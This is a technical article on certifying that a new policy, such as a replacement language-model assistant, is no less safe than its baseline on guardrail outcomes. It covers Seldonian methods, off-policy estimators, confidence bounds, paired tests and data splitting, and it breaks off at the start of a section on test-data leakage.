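# Safe policy selection under guardrail constraints: certifying that a new policy is no less safe than the one it replaces

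## What it means to certify that a policy is no less safe

Safe policy selection is the problem of deciding, from data already collected, whether a new decision rule can replace a trusted one without making specified safety outcomes worse. Researchers have studied it in insulin dosing, marketing and the messages a company sends its users, and it also arises with language models.

Suppose an operator runs an assistant that answers questions from the public. She has a year of logs containing prompts, responses, and graders' marks for whether each response was helpful and whether it was harmless. Her engineers offer a replacement that looks more helpful. She must accept or reject it before the public has used it, and she wants evidence that it would do no more harm than the current assistant.

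Both assistants are policies. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. For a language model, the situations are prompts and the actions are responses. The assistant now in service is the baseline policy, which stays in place if no replacement passes, and the replacement is a candidate policy. Helpfulness is the goal outcome, which the engineers want to improve. Harmlessness is a guardrail outcome, which must not get worse by more than a margin, the largest loss relative to the baseline that the operator will tolerate. She may set the margin at zero. Because she has only a finite sample, she cannot rule out a mistake, so she also sets an error level, which is the largest probability she will tolerate of accepting a policy that breaks a guardrail.

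A policy value is the average of an outcome when a given policy acts. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, write the value of policy π for outcome j as

V_j(π) = E[ Σ_k π(k, X) · μ_j(k, X) ]

where X is a situation drawn at random, π(k, X) is the probability that the policy takes action k there, and μ_j(k, X) is the expected outcome if it does. Say that one prompt in ten asks for something dangerous, that the baseline refuses 80% of those, and that no response to any other prompt does harm. The baseline's value for harmlessness is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. A candidate that refuses only half of the dangerous prompts has a value of 0.95.

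### Origins

The guarantee comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm learns a policy from recorded rewards. The algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) lets the user choose a lower bound on performance and a probability δ. It returns a policy that performs below the bound with probability at most δ. If the data cannot support any new policy, it returns "No Solution Found". This line of work is called safe policy improvement. Most of this work guarded only the reward, so it did not protect other outcomes a user might care about.

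The Seldonian framework removed that limit. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues set it out in a 2017 preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, and then in a 2019 *Science* paper, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user supplies one or more measures g of undesirable behaviour, where g above zero means the behaviour has occurred. The designer must then produce an algorithm a such that, for random data D, Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

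The word "guardrail" comes from A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) describes guardrail metrics at Microsoft as metrics that do not indicate a feature's success but that the company does not want to harm significantly, such as page load time. Almost any new feature slows a page slightly, and Microsoft tolerates that, but it generally does not allow a large slowdown. Spotify reports on its *guardrail metric* page that it rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrails detect regressions. Cho and colleagues, who work at Cornell, Meta and Netflix, combined the two traditions by applying the probabilistic guarantee to a whole set of guardrails.

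### The formal requirement

Let S be the set of guardrails, π₀ the baseline, and π̂ whatever policy the selection procedure returns. Each guardrail j has a tolerance w_j that is zero or negative. Cho and colleagues call a procedure safe if

P( V_j(π̂) < (1 + w_j) · V_j(π₀) for at least one j in S ) ≤ α

The requirement is that the procedure has at most an α chance of returning a policy that achieves less than the agreed fraction of the baseline's value on at least one guardrail. A tolerance of −0.02 means that the new policy must keep at least 98% of the baseline's value. The strict version of the requirement holds at every sample size. Cho and colleagues also define a looser version that holds only in the limit of large samples, because the strict methods tend to be too conservative in practice.

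To meet the requirement, a procedure computes a lower confidence bound on V_j(π) − (1 + w_j)V_j(π₀) for each guardrail j. This bound is a number that lies below the true difference with at least a chosen probability. A safety test accepts the candidate only if every bound is above zero.

Setting w_j = 0 means that the operator tolerates no loss on the guardrail. A candidate must then be demonstrably better than the baseline on that guardrail to be certified as no worse. A candidate exactly as harmless as the baseline meets the requirement but will rarely pass, because a 95% lower bound on a true difference of zero exceeds zero at most one time in twenty.

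When higher values of an outcome are worse, the test instead requires an upper confidence bound to lie below a ceiling. Cho and colleagues had such an outcome in their application, which was to choose which users should receive text messages. They required that user retention not fall (w = 0) and allowed the cost of the messages to rise by up to 50%, at an error level of 0.1. Retention was both the goal and a guardrail, which the definition permits.

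Because the tolerance is a proportion, it matters whether the operator counts good outcomes or bad ones. For the assistant with a harmless rate of 0.98 and a tolerance of −0.01, the floor is 0.9702, so harmful responses may rise from 2% to almost 3%, an increase of nearly half. If the operator had tracked the harmful rate instead and let it grow by one percent, the ceiling would have been 2.02%. A fixed margin avoids this problem. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses one, requiring the new policy's value to be at least the baseline's minus a constant ζ, with probability above 1 − δ.

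In Cho and colleagues' formula, α bounds the probability of violating at least one guardrail j, so it covers all the guardrails together. The Seldonian form sets a separate δ for each constraint. With three constraints at 5% each, the chance that the returned policy breaks at least one could be as high as 15%, but Thomas and colleagues point out in the preprint that a user can combine several constraints into a single joint one.

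α limits how often the procedure would accept an unsafe policy over repeated draws of data. It is not the probability that a given policy is unsafe, because a policy either breaks a guardrail or it does not, and only the data are random. Thomas and colleagues noted in 2015 that calling a policy safe states a belief given the observed data, not a property of the policy itself. The guarantee can therefore hold even when many of the deployed policies are unsafe. Suppose an operator tests 100 candidates over the years, each on fresh data, and 90 of them break a guardrail. At α = 0.05, she may accept four or five of the 90. If her test also passes half of the ten safe candidates, nearly half of the policies she deploys are unsafe.

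### No worse, good enough, or better overall

"No worse than the baseline" is a relative requirement, which people often confuse with an absolute one, "harm below a fixed threshold". In the insulin study of Thomas and colleagues, the requirement was relative, since a new dosing policy must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than it is under the current policy. Their study of university admissions data set an absolute limit on an algorithm that predicted students' grades. Its average errors for men and for women had to be within 0.05 of each other, regardless of how any earlier predictor had performed. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also uses an absolute target, and its method takes a safe policy and a chosen level of risk as inputs.

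Neither the relative nor the absolute requirement implies the other. If the baseline is harmless 90% of the time and the threshold is 95%, a candidate at 92% meets the relative requirement but not the absolute one. With the same threshold and a baseline at 99%, a candidate at 96% meets the absolute requirement but not the relative one.

A third requirement is only that the new policy be better on average across all outcomes, usually measured by a weighted sum. Suppose the baseline's responses are helpful 60% of the time and harmless 98% of the time, while the candidate's are helpful 70% of the time and harmless 95% of the time. With equal weights, the score rises from 0.79 to 0.825, even though the rate of harmful responses rises from 2% to 5%.

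Weighting harmlessness more heavily does not guarantee that a new policy is no less safe, because for any fixed weight, a large enough gain in helpfulness outweighs the same loss in harmlessness. With a weight of 4 on harmlessness and 1 on helpfulness, the candidate loses 0.12 and gains 0.10, so it is rejected. But another candidate that is equally harmful, and helpful 75% of the time, gains 0.15 and is accepted. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), which extends a method of safe policy improvement to several objectives, accordingly finds that a guarantee for each objective needs an explicit constraint on each.

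In their preprint, Thomas and colleagues add a penalty for discrimination to an ordinary regression. They show that a penalty weight half as large as it should be leads to much more discrimination than intended, while one twice as large as it should be adds needless prediction error. Even a very large weight can't rule out discrimination when the sample is small, because noise can make a solution show none in the data and plenty afterwards. A penalty also proved unreliable in the insulin study, which used a simulator of human metabolism. The standard algorithm's reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, but the algorithm still often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials.

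There is still a case for trading outcomes off against one another. *AgentX* (2026), which describes software agents that run experiments on an industrial recommender system, argues that strict vetoes by single indicators suppress beneficial changes, and prefers composite "economic-exchange" metrics. It keeps a hard block for severe deterioration and sends moderate cases to a human reviewer. This approach seems sensible where the outcomes can be valued on a common scale, as viewing time and purchases may be. It is much less persuasive where the guardrail is injury to a person. An operator who adopts it can also no longer claim that each guardrail holds.

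### The burden of proof

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify uses non-inferiority tests for guardrails. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the change has worsened the metric by the full margin or more, and the change passes only if the data refute that. An ordinary significance test is the wrong way round for a guardrail, because it starts from the assumption that the change does nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a team hopes to increase minutes of music played and has to show that minutes of podcasts have not dropped by more than the margin.

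In an invented example, the two tests give different results. Graders find 10 harmful responses from the baseline and 15 from the candidate, on 500 prompts each. An ordinary test for deterioration at the 5% level finds no significant difference (p is about 0.16). But the same data are compatible with an increase of up to 2.6 percentage points, which would more than double the harmful rate, so the candidate fails a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point. It would fail even with 10 harmful responses on each side, because an increase of about 1.5 points would still be plausible. With about 1,100 prompts each and both rates at 2%, it would pass.

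When engineers collect less data, they can more easily say that they found no harm, but they have more trouble showing that any harm is within the margin. A very large sample can reveal a drop that is statistically significant but well inside the margin. Schultzberg and colleagues explain that Spotify tests for both deterioration and non-inferiority, so a guardrail metric can pass the non-inferiority test and still raise an alarm if it is clearly falling.

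Placing the burden of proof on the candidate means that some good candidates fail for lack of data. The reason to accept this is that the operator already has a year's experience with the baseline and none with the candidate. That reason weakens as the baseline gets worse.

### Keeping the baseline

When no candidate passes, the procedure returns the baseline. This can never violate the relative requirement, because the baseline is no worse than itself. But a procedure that always returned the baseline would be safe and useless, as Thomas and colleagues concede about an algorithm that only ever answers "No Solution Found". For this reason, researchers report a second measure alongside the error rate. Cho and colleagues use the detection rate, the probability that a method returns a policy other than the baseline. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) separates a mistake rate, the probability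 of returning a policy worse than the baseline, from an improvement rate, the probability of returning a strictly better one.

Falling back on the current policy also makes sense only if that policy is acceptable. The preprint by Thomas and colleagues limits the approach mainly to settings where an existing mechanism already makes the decisions, and acknowledges that "no solution" is not an available answer in some applications. A patient with a tolerable dosing rule can stay on it for another few months while data accumulate. But if an operator's current assistant gives harmful responses to one prompt in ten, rejecting every candidate leaves that rate unchanged, and a candidate certified at zero margin might be hardly any better. The operator therefore needs a separate, absolute judgement of the baseline before the relative test means much. The baseline's harmful-response rate is easy to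 estimate when the baseline produced the logs, because it is a simple average over them. The candidate's rate is harder to estimate because the candidate has not yet responded to any prompts.

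## Estimating a candidate's safety from existing data and bounding the error

The operator can often draw a few thousand prompts from recent traffic, run the candidate on them privately, have graders score the responses, and average the scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) treats this as the usual situation with language models, since generating text is cheap and only the grading is expensive. In other fields this is impossible. A hospital cannot rerun last year's patients under a new treatment rule, so it has only the records of what its doctors did. Estimating one policy's value from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation.

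Even with a language model, some outcomes depend on how a person reacts. For example, no private test can reveal whether a user will come back next month.

The scores also have to measure the right thing. Many teams replace human graders with a cheap language model, and a confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's bias. Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and treated a stronger model's scores as the truth. In 50 repetitions, the 95% confidence intervals computed from a cheap judge's raw scores never contained the true value. When they first calibrated the judge against a small sample of the stronger model's scores, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

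### Reweighting a log

Suppose that only a log exists. It holds situations, actions and outcomes produced by a logging policy, which is often the baseline itself. Write q(k, X) for the probability that the logging policy takes action k in situation X. Multiplying and dividing each term by q leaves the candidate's value unchanged:

V(π) = E[ Σ_k π(k, X) · μ(k, X) ]

V(π) = E[ Σ_k q(k, X) · (π(k, X) / q(k, X)) · μ(k, X) ]

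The second line averages over actions drawn with probability q, which is how the logging policy chose its actions. The candidate's value therefore equals the expected value of ρY in the log, where Y is the recorded outcome and ρ = π(A, X)/q(A, X) is the importance weight of the logged action A. If the candidate would take an action twice as often as the logging policy, that action's outcome gets a weight of 2. Averaging ρY over the n records gives the inverse-propensity estimator, named for q, which statisticians call the propensity.

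The assistant from the earlier example refuses 80% of dangerous prompts, and the candidate refuses 50%. An answer to a dangerous prompt always does harm. Here are five dangerous prompts from the baseline's log.

| Prompt | Logged action | Baseline's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight ρ | Harmless, Y | ρY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refuse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 2 | refuse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
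| 3 | answer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | refuse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 5 | refuse | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 |

The last column adds up to 2.5, so the estimate is 2.5/5 = 0.5, which is the candidate's true harmless rate on these prompts. The plain average of the log is 0.8.

The estimate matches exactly only because this log happens to contain one answer in five. The baseline would refuse all five prompts about a third of the time, and the estimate would then be 0.625. With two answers in the log, it would be 0.375. A common variant, the self-normalised estimator, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. It usually varies less but is slightly biased in small samples. That bias could be dangerous here, because on a log of five refusals the estimator returns a perfect score of 1.0, even though the candidate answers half of all dangerous prompts.

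The inverse-propensity estimator is right on average only if the operator knows q. Cho and colleagues can assume this because their data come from an experiment whose designers set the probabilities. They also assume overlap, meaning that the logging policy gives every action a probability of at least c > 0 in every situation. The logging policy must also not have used information missing from the log. A doctor who treats the patients who look sickest breaks this condition if nobody recorded how the patients looked.

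Without overlap, the log contains nothing about some of the candidate's actions. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) prove in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that the estimate is then too low on average, provided that the outcome is never negative. This errs on the safe side when the outcome is the rate of harmless responses, because each missing action counts as always harmful. But if an operator instead estimates the rate of harmful responses and wants an upper bound on it, missing actions count as never harmful and the candidate looks safer than it is. With logged data it is therefore better to define the guardrail as the rate of harmless responses and bound it from below.

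### Long sequences and poor overlap

Where a policy makes a series of decisions, as a doctor does in adjusting a dose every few hours, the weight of the whole series is the product of the weights at each step:

ρ = Π_t π(a_t, x_t) / q(a_t, x_t)

These products spread out quickly as the number of requests grows. If a conversation contains ten dangerous requests and both assistants keep the probabilities in the table, its weight can range from 0.625¹⁰, about 0.009, to 2.5¹⁰, about 9,500, although the average is exactly 1. The variance is the average squared weight minus 1. For one request, the average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.5625. For ten requests it is 1.5625¹⁰, or about 87, and for twenty it is about 7,500.

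A standard measure of this loss of information is the effective sample size, (Σρ)²/Σρ², roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative. It is close to n divided by the average squared weight. A log of 4,000 conversations with ten dangerous requests each is therefore about as informative as 46 equally weighted conversations. With twenty requests each, one or two conversations would determine the whole estimate.

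In real logs, a few records can carry most of the weight. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) compared treatment policies on 500 patient records. Even with the importance ratio at each step capped at 20, a language model's policy had an effective sample size of 2.1, and a single record carried 63% of the total weight. Lee et al. note that the effective sample size does not measure the reliability of their main estimator, which fits a model of outcomes instead of reweighting whole records.

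Effective sample size is a useful but imperfect warning of estimation error, useful because it needs only the logged actions and their probabilities. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.41 between effective sample size and the error of inverse-propensity estimates over 540 benchmark settings. In the same benchmark, a logging policy that rarely varied its actions did little harm to the estimates as long as it favoured the same actions as the policy under evaluation. When it favoured different ones, making it less random raised the share of settings with a typical error above 10% from 8% to 32%.

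*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats the logging policy as a design choice made in advance. The usual estimators have good asymptotic guarantees, but in finite samples the logging policy strongly affects both bias and variance. An operator who expects to test candidates next year could make her baseline more random now. This has a drawback for a guardrail outcome, since the assistant would take some actions more often just because they are currently estimated to be worse.

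### Adding a model of the outcome

Another way to reduce the variance is to predict outcomes and use the weights only to correct the predictions. Let μ̂(k, X) be a model's prediction of the outcome if the policy takes action k in situation X. The doubly robust estimator is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_k π(k, X_i) · μ̂(k, X_i) + ρ_i · (Y_i − μ̂(A_i, X_i)) ]

The first term inside the brackets is the predicted outcome under the candidate. The second is the model's error on the logged action, weighted by ρ.

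Suppose that the model correctly predicts that refusals are harmless but wrongly gives answers to dangerous prompts a 60% chance of being harmless. Its prediction for the candidate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, while the true value is 0.5. The one answer in the five-row log did harm, so its correction is 2.5 × (0 − 0.6) = −1.5. Averaged over the five rows, this lowers the estimate by 0.3, to the true value. If the log had contained only refusals, every correction would have been zero and the estimate would have stayed at 0.8.

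The estimator is called doubly robust because, in large samples, it is right if either the outcome model or the action probabilities are correct. When the operator knows the probabilities, a poor model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as she fits the model on different records from those it predicts. Cho and colleagues split the data into folds and predict each fold with a model trained on the others. They note that, under mild conditions, no other estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

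The choice of estimator can determine whether an evaluation detects an improvement. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) compares estimators in a simulation of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. Two of the three learning methods produced policies better than the one that generated the data. Self-normalised importance weighting, combined with a lower bound, never detected the improvement, but a doubly robust estimator and a purely model-based one did. Radi and colleagues recommend estimators that depend less on the logging policy, which they had to estimate because they assumed its probabilities were unknown.

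That advice makes good policies easier to find, but it is a riskier basis for a guardrail. A purely model-based estimate has no correction term, so it would have stayed at 0.8 in the example even with the harmful answer in the log. Its lower bound would apply to the safety the model predicts rather than the policy's actual safety.

### Logs of language models

A language model writes a response one token at a time, so the weight of a 300-token response is a product of 300 ratios. Landesberg and Narayan tested whether logs are still useful in this setting. Their logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, and they tried to estimate the quality of four other policies from its responses. One was a clone with the same model and instructions but a different random seed.

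Every weight for the clone should have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan obtained the probabilities by feeding each logged response back through the model and reading off the probability of each token. They suspect that details of how the commercial interface splits and scores text corrupted these numbers. Small errors of this kind compound when the ratios are multiplied together.

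Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size for one policy from 0.6% to 95%, but the estimates still ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Scoring fresh responses with the calibrated judge ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly. A doubly robust combination of fresh responses and logged data got 94.1% right, so adding the logged data did not improve accuracy.

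Landesberg and Narayan explain this by a floor under the standard error that no smoothing can remove:

SE ≥ (σ / √n) · (a / √b) · √(1 + χ²)

Here a is the candidate's probability of producing a response in the region of its typical responses, b is the logging policy's probability of producing one in the same region, χ² measures how differently the two policies behave inside that region, and σ is the noise in the outcome. With a set at 0.9, b was between 0.19 and 0.49 for the policies other than the clone. The total inflation of the standard error was estimated at 24 to 61 times.

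They stress the low value of b, but their own formula puts a/√b at only about 1.3 to 2.1. Most of the inflation must therefore come from the mismatch inside the region, and estimates of that mismatch rely on the token probabilities that the clone had shown to be unreliable. This makes the size of the floor doubtful, though not the failure itself, and an operator who can generate fresh responses should do so.

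Logs remain useful when the policy chooses among a few options. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) evaluates a coaching assistant by its choice of tool and conversational style rather than its exact words. Few of the weights were large, and a cap of 50 affected at most 0.29% of them. The study treats each turn as a separate decision and does not claim that its estimates are unbiased for whole conversations. A special estimator exists for policies that sample N responses and keep the one with the highest score, but *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) reports that its effective sample size falls from 3,973 prompts to about 25 at N = 256.

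### From an estimate to a lower bound

Whether the data are fresh or logged, the operator now has n numbers, either graders' marks or weighted marks, whose average estimates the value she wants to know. A lower confidence bound subtracts an allowance for sampling error from that average. Let r be the width of the range in which each number must lie, s the standard deviation of the numbers, and δ the error level for a single test.

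Hoeffding's inequality sets the allowance at

r · √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

It assumes only that the numbers are independent and lie within the range. The allowance has to cover every distribution within that range, so it is the same whether the numbers vary a lot or hardly at all.

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, make the same assumptions but use the variance in the data. Their allowance is

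s · √( 2 ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7r · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

When the numbers vary little, the first term is small. The range appears in the second term, but it is divided by n − 1 rather than √n, so its effect shrinks much faster as data accumulate. The logarithm contains 2/δ rather than 1/δ because δ must also cover the chance that the sample variance is misleadingly low.

Student's t gives the allowance t · s/√n, where t is about 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound in a large sample. It doesn't require a known range for the data, but it assumes the average is normally distributed, which becomes nearly true for most data as n grows.

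The bootstrap does not assume a normal distribution. The operator draws n numbers from her data with replacement, records their average, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. In the simplest version, the 5th percentile of those averages is the 95% lower bound. A refined version called BCa adjusts the percentile for bias and skew. The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the population it came from, which again requires enough data.

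The Hoeffding and Maurer–Pontil bounds hold at every sample size, while the t and bootstrap bounds are only asymptotic, so their error rate approaches δ as the sample grows. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "safe" if it uses a bound that holds at every sample size and "semi-safe" if it relies on a false but reasonable assumption. Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024) use the bootstrap in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, so they promise an error probability of approximately δ, not at most δ.

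This difference can matter when harms are rare. If a candidate does harm on 1% of prompts and the operator tests it on 100, there is a 37% chance that she sees no harmful response. In that case, every mark is 1, the standard deviation is zero, and every bootstrap resample averages 1. Both asymptotic methods then give a lower bound of 1.0, which is above the true value of 0.99, so their real error rate is at least 37% instead of the intended 5%. Hoeffding's bound on the same data is about 0.88, which is valid but not very useful.

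### How the bounds compared in 2015

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh wanted a bound that would remain useful when many weights are multiplied together. They used 100,000 simulated mountain-car runs of up to 20 steps to bound the value of a new policy on a scale from 0 to 1. The weighted outcomes averaged 0.191. The largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion, and the range r has to allow for the largest possible outcome. Hoeffding's 95% lower bound was −5,831,000, and Maurer and Pontil's was −129,703. Anderson's older inequality, which depends on the largest observed outcome rather than on the range, gave 0.055.

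Their own bound was 0.154. It caps every weighted outcome at a threshold. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. It also limits the outcomes to a range between zero and the threshold. They set aside a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold, which was near 100 here. The method requires nonnegative outcomes and works only for lower bounds, which is another reason to count harmless responses rather than harmful ones.

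Thomas and colleagues also tried the method on a simulator built from the data of a large company's website, where a policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per user. The new policy was about 12% better than the old one, but their bound needed data from two million simulated users to show with 95% confidence that it was better at all. They considered this practical for a site with several hundred thousand visitors a day, but a hospital could not collect data at nearly that rate.

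Their next paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, compared error rates by drawing samples of 20 to 2,000 numbers from a skewed distribution with a long upper tail, similar to that of weighted outcomes, and computing 95% lower bounds 100,000 times. The capped bound was never wrong, so it was much more cautious than it needed to be. Student's t was too cautious in small samples, but its error rate approached 5% in large ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed around 5% throughout. Thomas's dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), repeated the test with a million trials and samples as small as five, and found that the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

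These results make the asymptotic methods look more reliable than they would be for rare harms. The data had a long tail of high values, which a small sample usually missed, so the average came out low, a safe error for a lower bound. Rare harms form a long tail of low values instead, and a small sample that misses them makes the candidate look too good.

### Bounding the difference

The safety test concerns the difference between the candidate's harmless rate and the baseline's. Comparing a lower bound for the candidate with an upper bound for the baseline wastes data, because it allows for the two estimates being wrong in opposite directions at the same time. That is unlikely if both policies respond to the same prompts, since a batch of unusually dangerous prompts makes both look worse.

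It is better to compute, for each prompt, the candidate's mark minus the baseline's, and to bound the average of these differences. The variance of a difference is

Var(candidate) + Var(baseline) − 2 · Cov(candidate, baseline)

so whenever the two sets of marks tend to rise and fall together, the difference varies less than it would for unrelated prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and observes that scores are likely to be positively correlated even for unrelated models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise recommends paired comparison in general. With a proportional tolerance w, the operator subtracts (1 + w) times the baseline's mark instead of the mark itself.

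The same idea works on logs. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate the difference directly by averaging

(π(A, X) − π₀(A, X)) / q(A, X) · Y

When the baseline produced the log, each record contributes (ρ − 1)Y to the estimated difference between the two policies, where Y is the logged outcome and ρ is the candidate's probability of taking the logged action divided by the baseline's. If the two probabilities are equal, the record contributes zero and adds no noise. A candidate that departs from the baseline in only a few situations is therefore much easier to compare with the baseline than to evaluate alone. In simulations of recommendation policies, the paired estimators detected true differences more often than a comparison of two separate confidence intervals did.

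Jeunen and Ustimenko reduce the variance further by subtracting a constant β from every outcome. This introduces no bias, because the factor multiplying Y averages to zero. In the five-row example, with β = 0.2, a refusal contributes (0.625 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.3 and an answer contributes (2.5 − 1) × (−0.2) = −0.3. Every record then gives the true difference, 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the variance is zero. In real data, with many actions and noisy outcomes, some variance will remain.

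### An example with 4,000 prompts

The operator runs both assistants on the same 4,000 prompts. The baseline gives a harmful response to 80 of them and the candidate to 72. These counts include 24 prompts to which both give a harmful response.

| | Baseline harmless | Baseline harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate harmless | 3,872 | 56 |
| Candidate harmful | 48 | 24 |

The difference in marks is +1 on the 56 prompts where only the baseline did harm, −1 on the 48 where only the candidate did, and 0 on the rest. The average difference is (56 − 48)/4,000 = +0.002, slightly in the candidate's favour. The variance is 104/4,000 − 0.002², or about 0.026, so the standard deviation is about 0.161. She has set a fixed margin of 0.005 and an error level of 5%. The candidate passes if the lower bound on the average difference is above −0.005.

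A difference between two marks can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so r = 2. This is easy to forget because Maurer and Pontil state their theorem for numbers between 0 and 1, where r = 1.

| Bound | Allowance | Lower bound | Passes at a margin of 0.005? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Student's t) | 1.645 × 0.161/√4,000 = 0.0042 | −0.0022 | yes |
| Maurer–Pontil | 0.0069 + 0.0043 = 0.0112 | −0.0092 | no |
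| Hoeffding | 2 × √(ln 20/8,000) = 0.0387 | −0.0367 | no |

The bootstrap would agree closely with the normal bound here. None of the methods would pass the candidate at a margin of zero.

Pairing changes the result. If she had computed a separate lower bound for the candidate and upper bound for the baseline, using the normal approximation and giving each bound half of the error level, the worst case would have been a drop of about 0.0065, and the candidate would have failed. The 24 shared violations reduce the variance by about 30% compared with using two separate sets of prompts. Getting the same reduction without pairing would require grading about 1,700 more prompts for each assistant.

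Hoeffding's bound cannot pass any candidate on this test, because a candidate would need about 135 fewer harmful responses than the baseline to clear the margin, and the baseline gave only 80. The Maurer–Pontil bound would pass a candidate that gave no harmful responses, even at a margin of zero. It rejects this candidate because, under its weaker assumptions, the sample is too small to rule out a loss of half a point.

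The normal bound seems the reasonable choice here because the assistants differ on 104 prompts, split almost evenly between the two, so the average is close to normally distributed. With only five such prompts, the approximation would be poor, and an operator guarding against severe injury would have good reason to insist on a bound that holds at every sample size and to collect the extra data it requires.

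Logged data would make that guarantee harder to obtain. Suppose the baseline generated all 4,000 records and gave every action a probability of at least 0.2. The weights could then be as large as 5, and (ρ − 1)Y could range from −1 to 4. The range term in the Maurer–Pontil bound would be about 0.011, more than twice the margin, before counting any variance. If the smallest probability were 0.02, that term would be about ten times as large.

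These calculations are for one guardrail and one candidate, and testing more of either requires a correction. They also assume that the operator chose the candidate before she looked at the 4,000 prompts. If her engineers had tried twenty versions on those prompts and given her the one with the fewest harmful responses, its count of 72 would be partly due to luck, and none of the bounds would hold as stated.

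## Choosing a candidate on some data and testing it on the rest

The standard method is to choose a candidate policy on one part of the data and test its safety on the rest, so that any luck that helped it get chosen doesn't carry over into the test.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* shows the danger of choosing and testing on the same data, using an example with only two policies. If a procedure tests both at error level δ and returns one that passes, its error rate can reach 2δ, because it makes an error whenever either test wrongly passes a policy. With twenty policies, all just bad enough to break a guardrail, and independent test errors, the chance that at least one passes at δ = 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

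A flexible search through millions of policies can fit the noise in a log almost perfectly. Suppose an assistant has two styles of answering, the baseline picks one at random for each prompt, and 98% of responses are harmless in either style. A search could build a policy that repeats the logged style wherever the response was harmless and switches to the other style wherever it was harmful. The importance weight is then 2 on every harmless record and 0 on every harmful one, so the inverse-propensity estimate of the harmless rate is 2 × 0.98 = 196%. With 4,000 records, the lower bound from Student's t is still about 195%, even though the policy's true harmless rate is 98%, the same as the baseline's.

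### The procedure and its proof

The method of Thomas and colleagues has four steps:

1. Split the records at random into a search set D₁ and a test set D₂. They put a fifth of the data in D₁.
2. Use D₁, in any way at all, to choose a single candidate π_c.
3. Compute the candidate's lower confidence bound on D₂.
4. Return the candidate if the bound clears the requirement. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in place.

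The regression algorithms in the Seldonian preprint by Thomas and colleagues follow the same steps with the same 20/80 split.

Let Δ(π) be a policy's value on the guardrail minus the lowest value the operator will accept. A policy is unsafe if Δ(π) < 0. Let L(π, D₂) be a lower bound on Δ(π), computed from the held-out data D₂, that exceeds Δ(π) with probability at most δ for any policy fixed in advance. The safety test accepts the candidate π_c if L(π_c, D₂) > 0.

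Fix any search set D₁. The candidate is now a fixed policy, because the search used nothing else, and D₂ is still a random sample. There are two cases:

- If Δ(π_c) ≥ 0, the candidate is safe and returning it is not an error.
- If Δ(π_c) < 0, the procedure makes an error only if L(π_c, D₂) > 0 > Δ(π_c). The bound would then exceed the true value, which happens with probability at most δ.

So P(error | D₁) ≤ δ for every possible D₁, and averaging over D₁ gives P(error) ≤ δ.

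The proof holds for any search method. Engineers can use a bad model of the outcomes, ignore the guardrail or try a million versions, and the error rate is still at most δ. A bad search only makes "No Solution Found" more likely. With an asymptotic bound, such as one based on Student's t, the same argument gives an error rate of approximately δ.

If the search has used D₂, the argument fails because D₂ is no longer a random sample once we know which candidate won. The test records are then more likely to be ones that make that candidate look better than it is. In the example with two styles, the weighted outcomes average 1.96 on the records used to choose the policy and 0.98 on new ones. For a search over N policies, the Seldonian preprint notes that the error rate can be as large as Nδ, up to a maximum of 1.

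### How test data leak into the search

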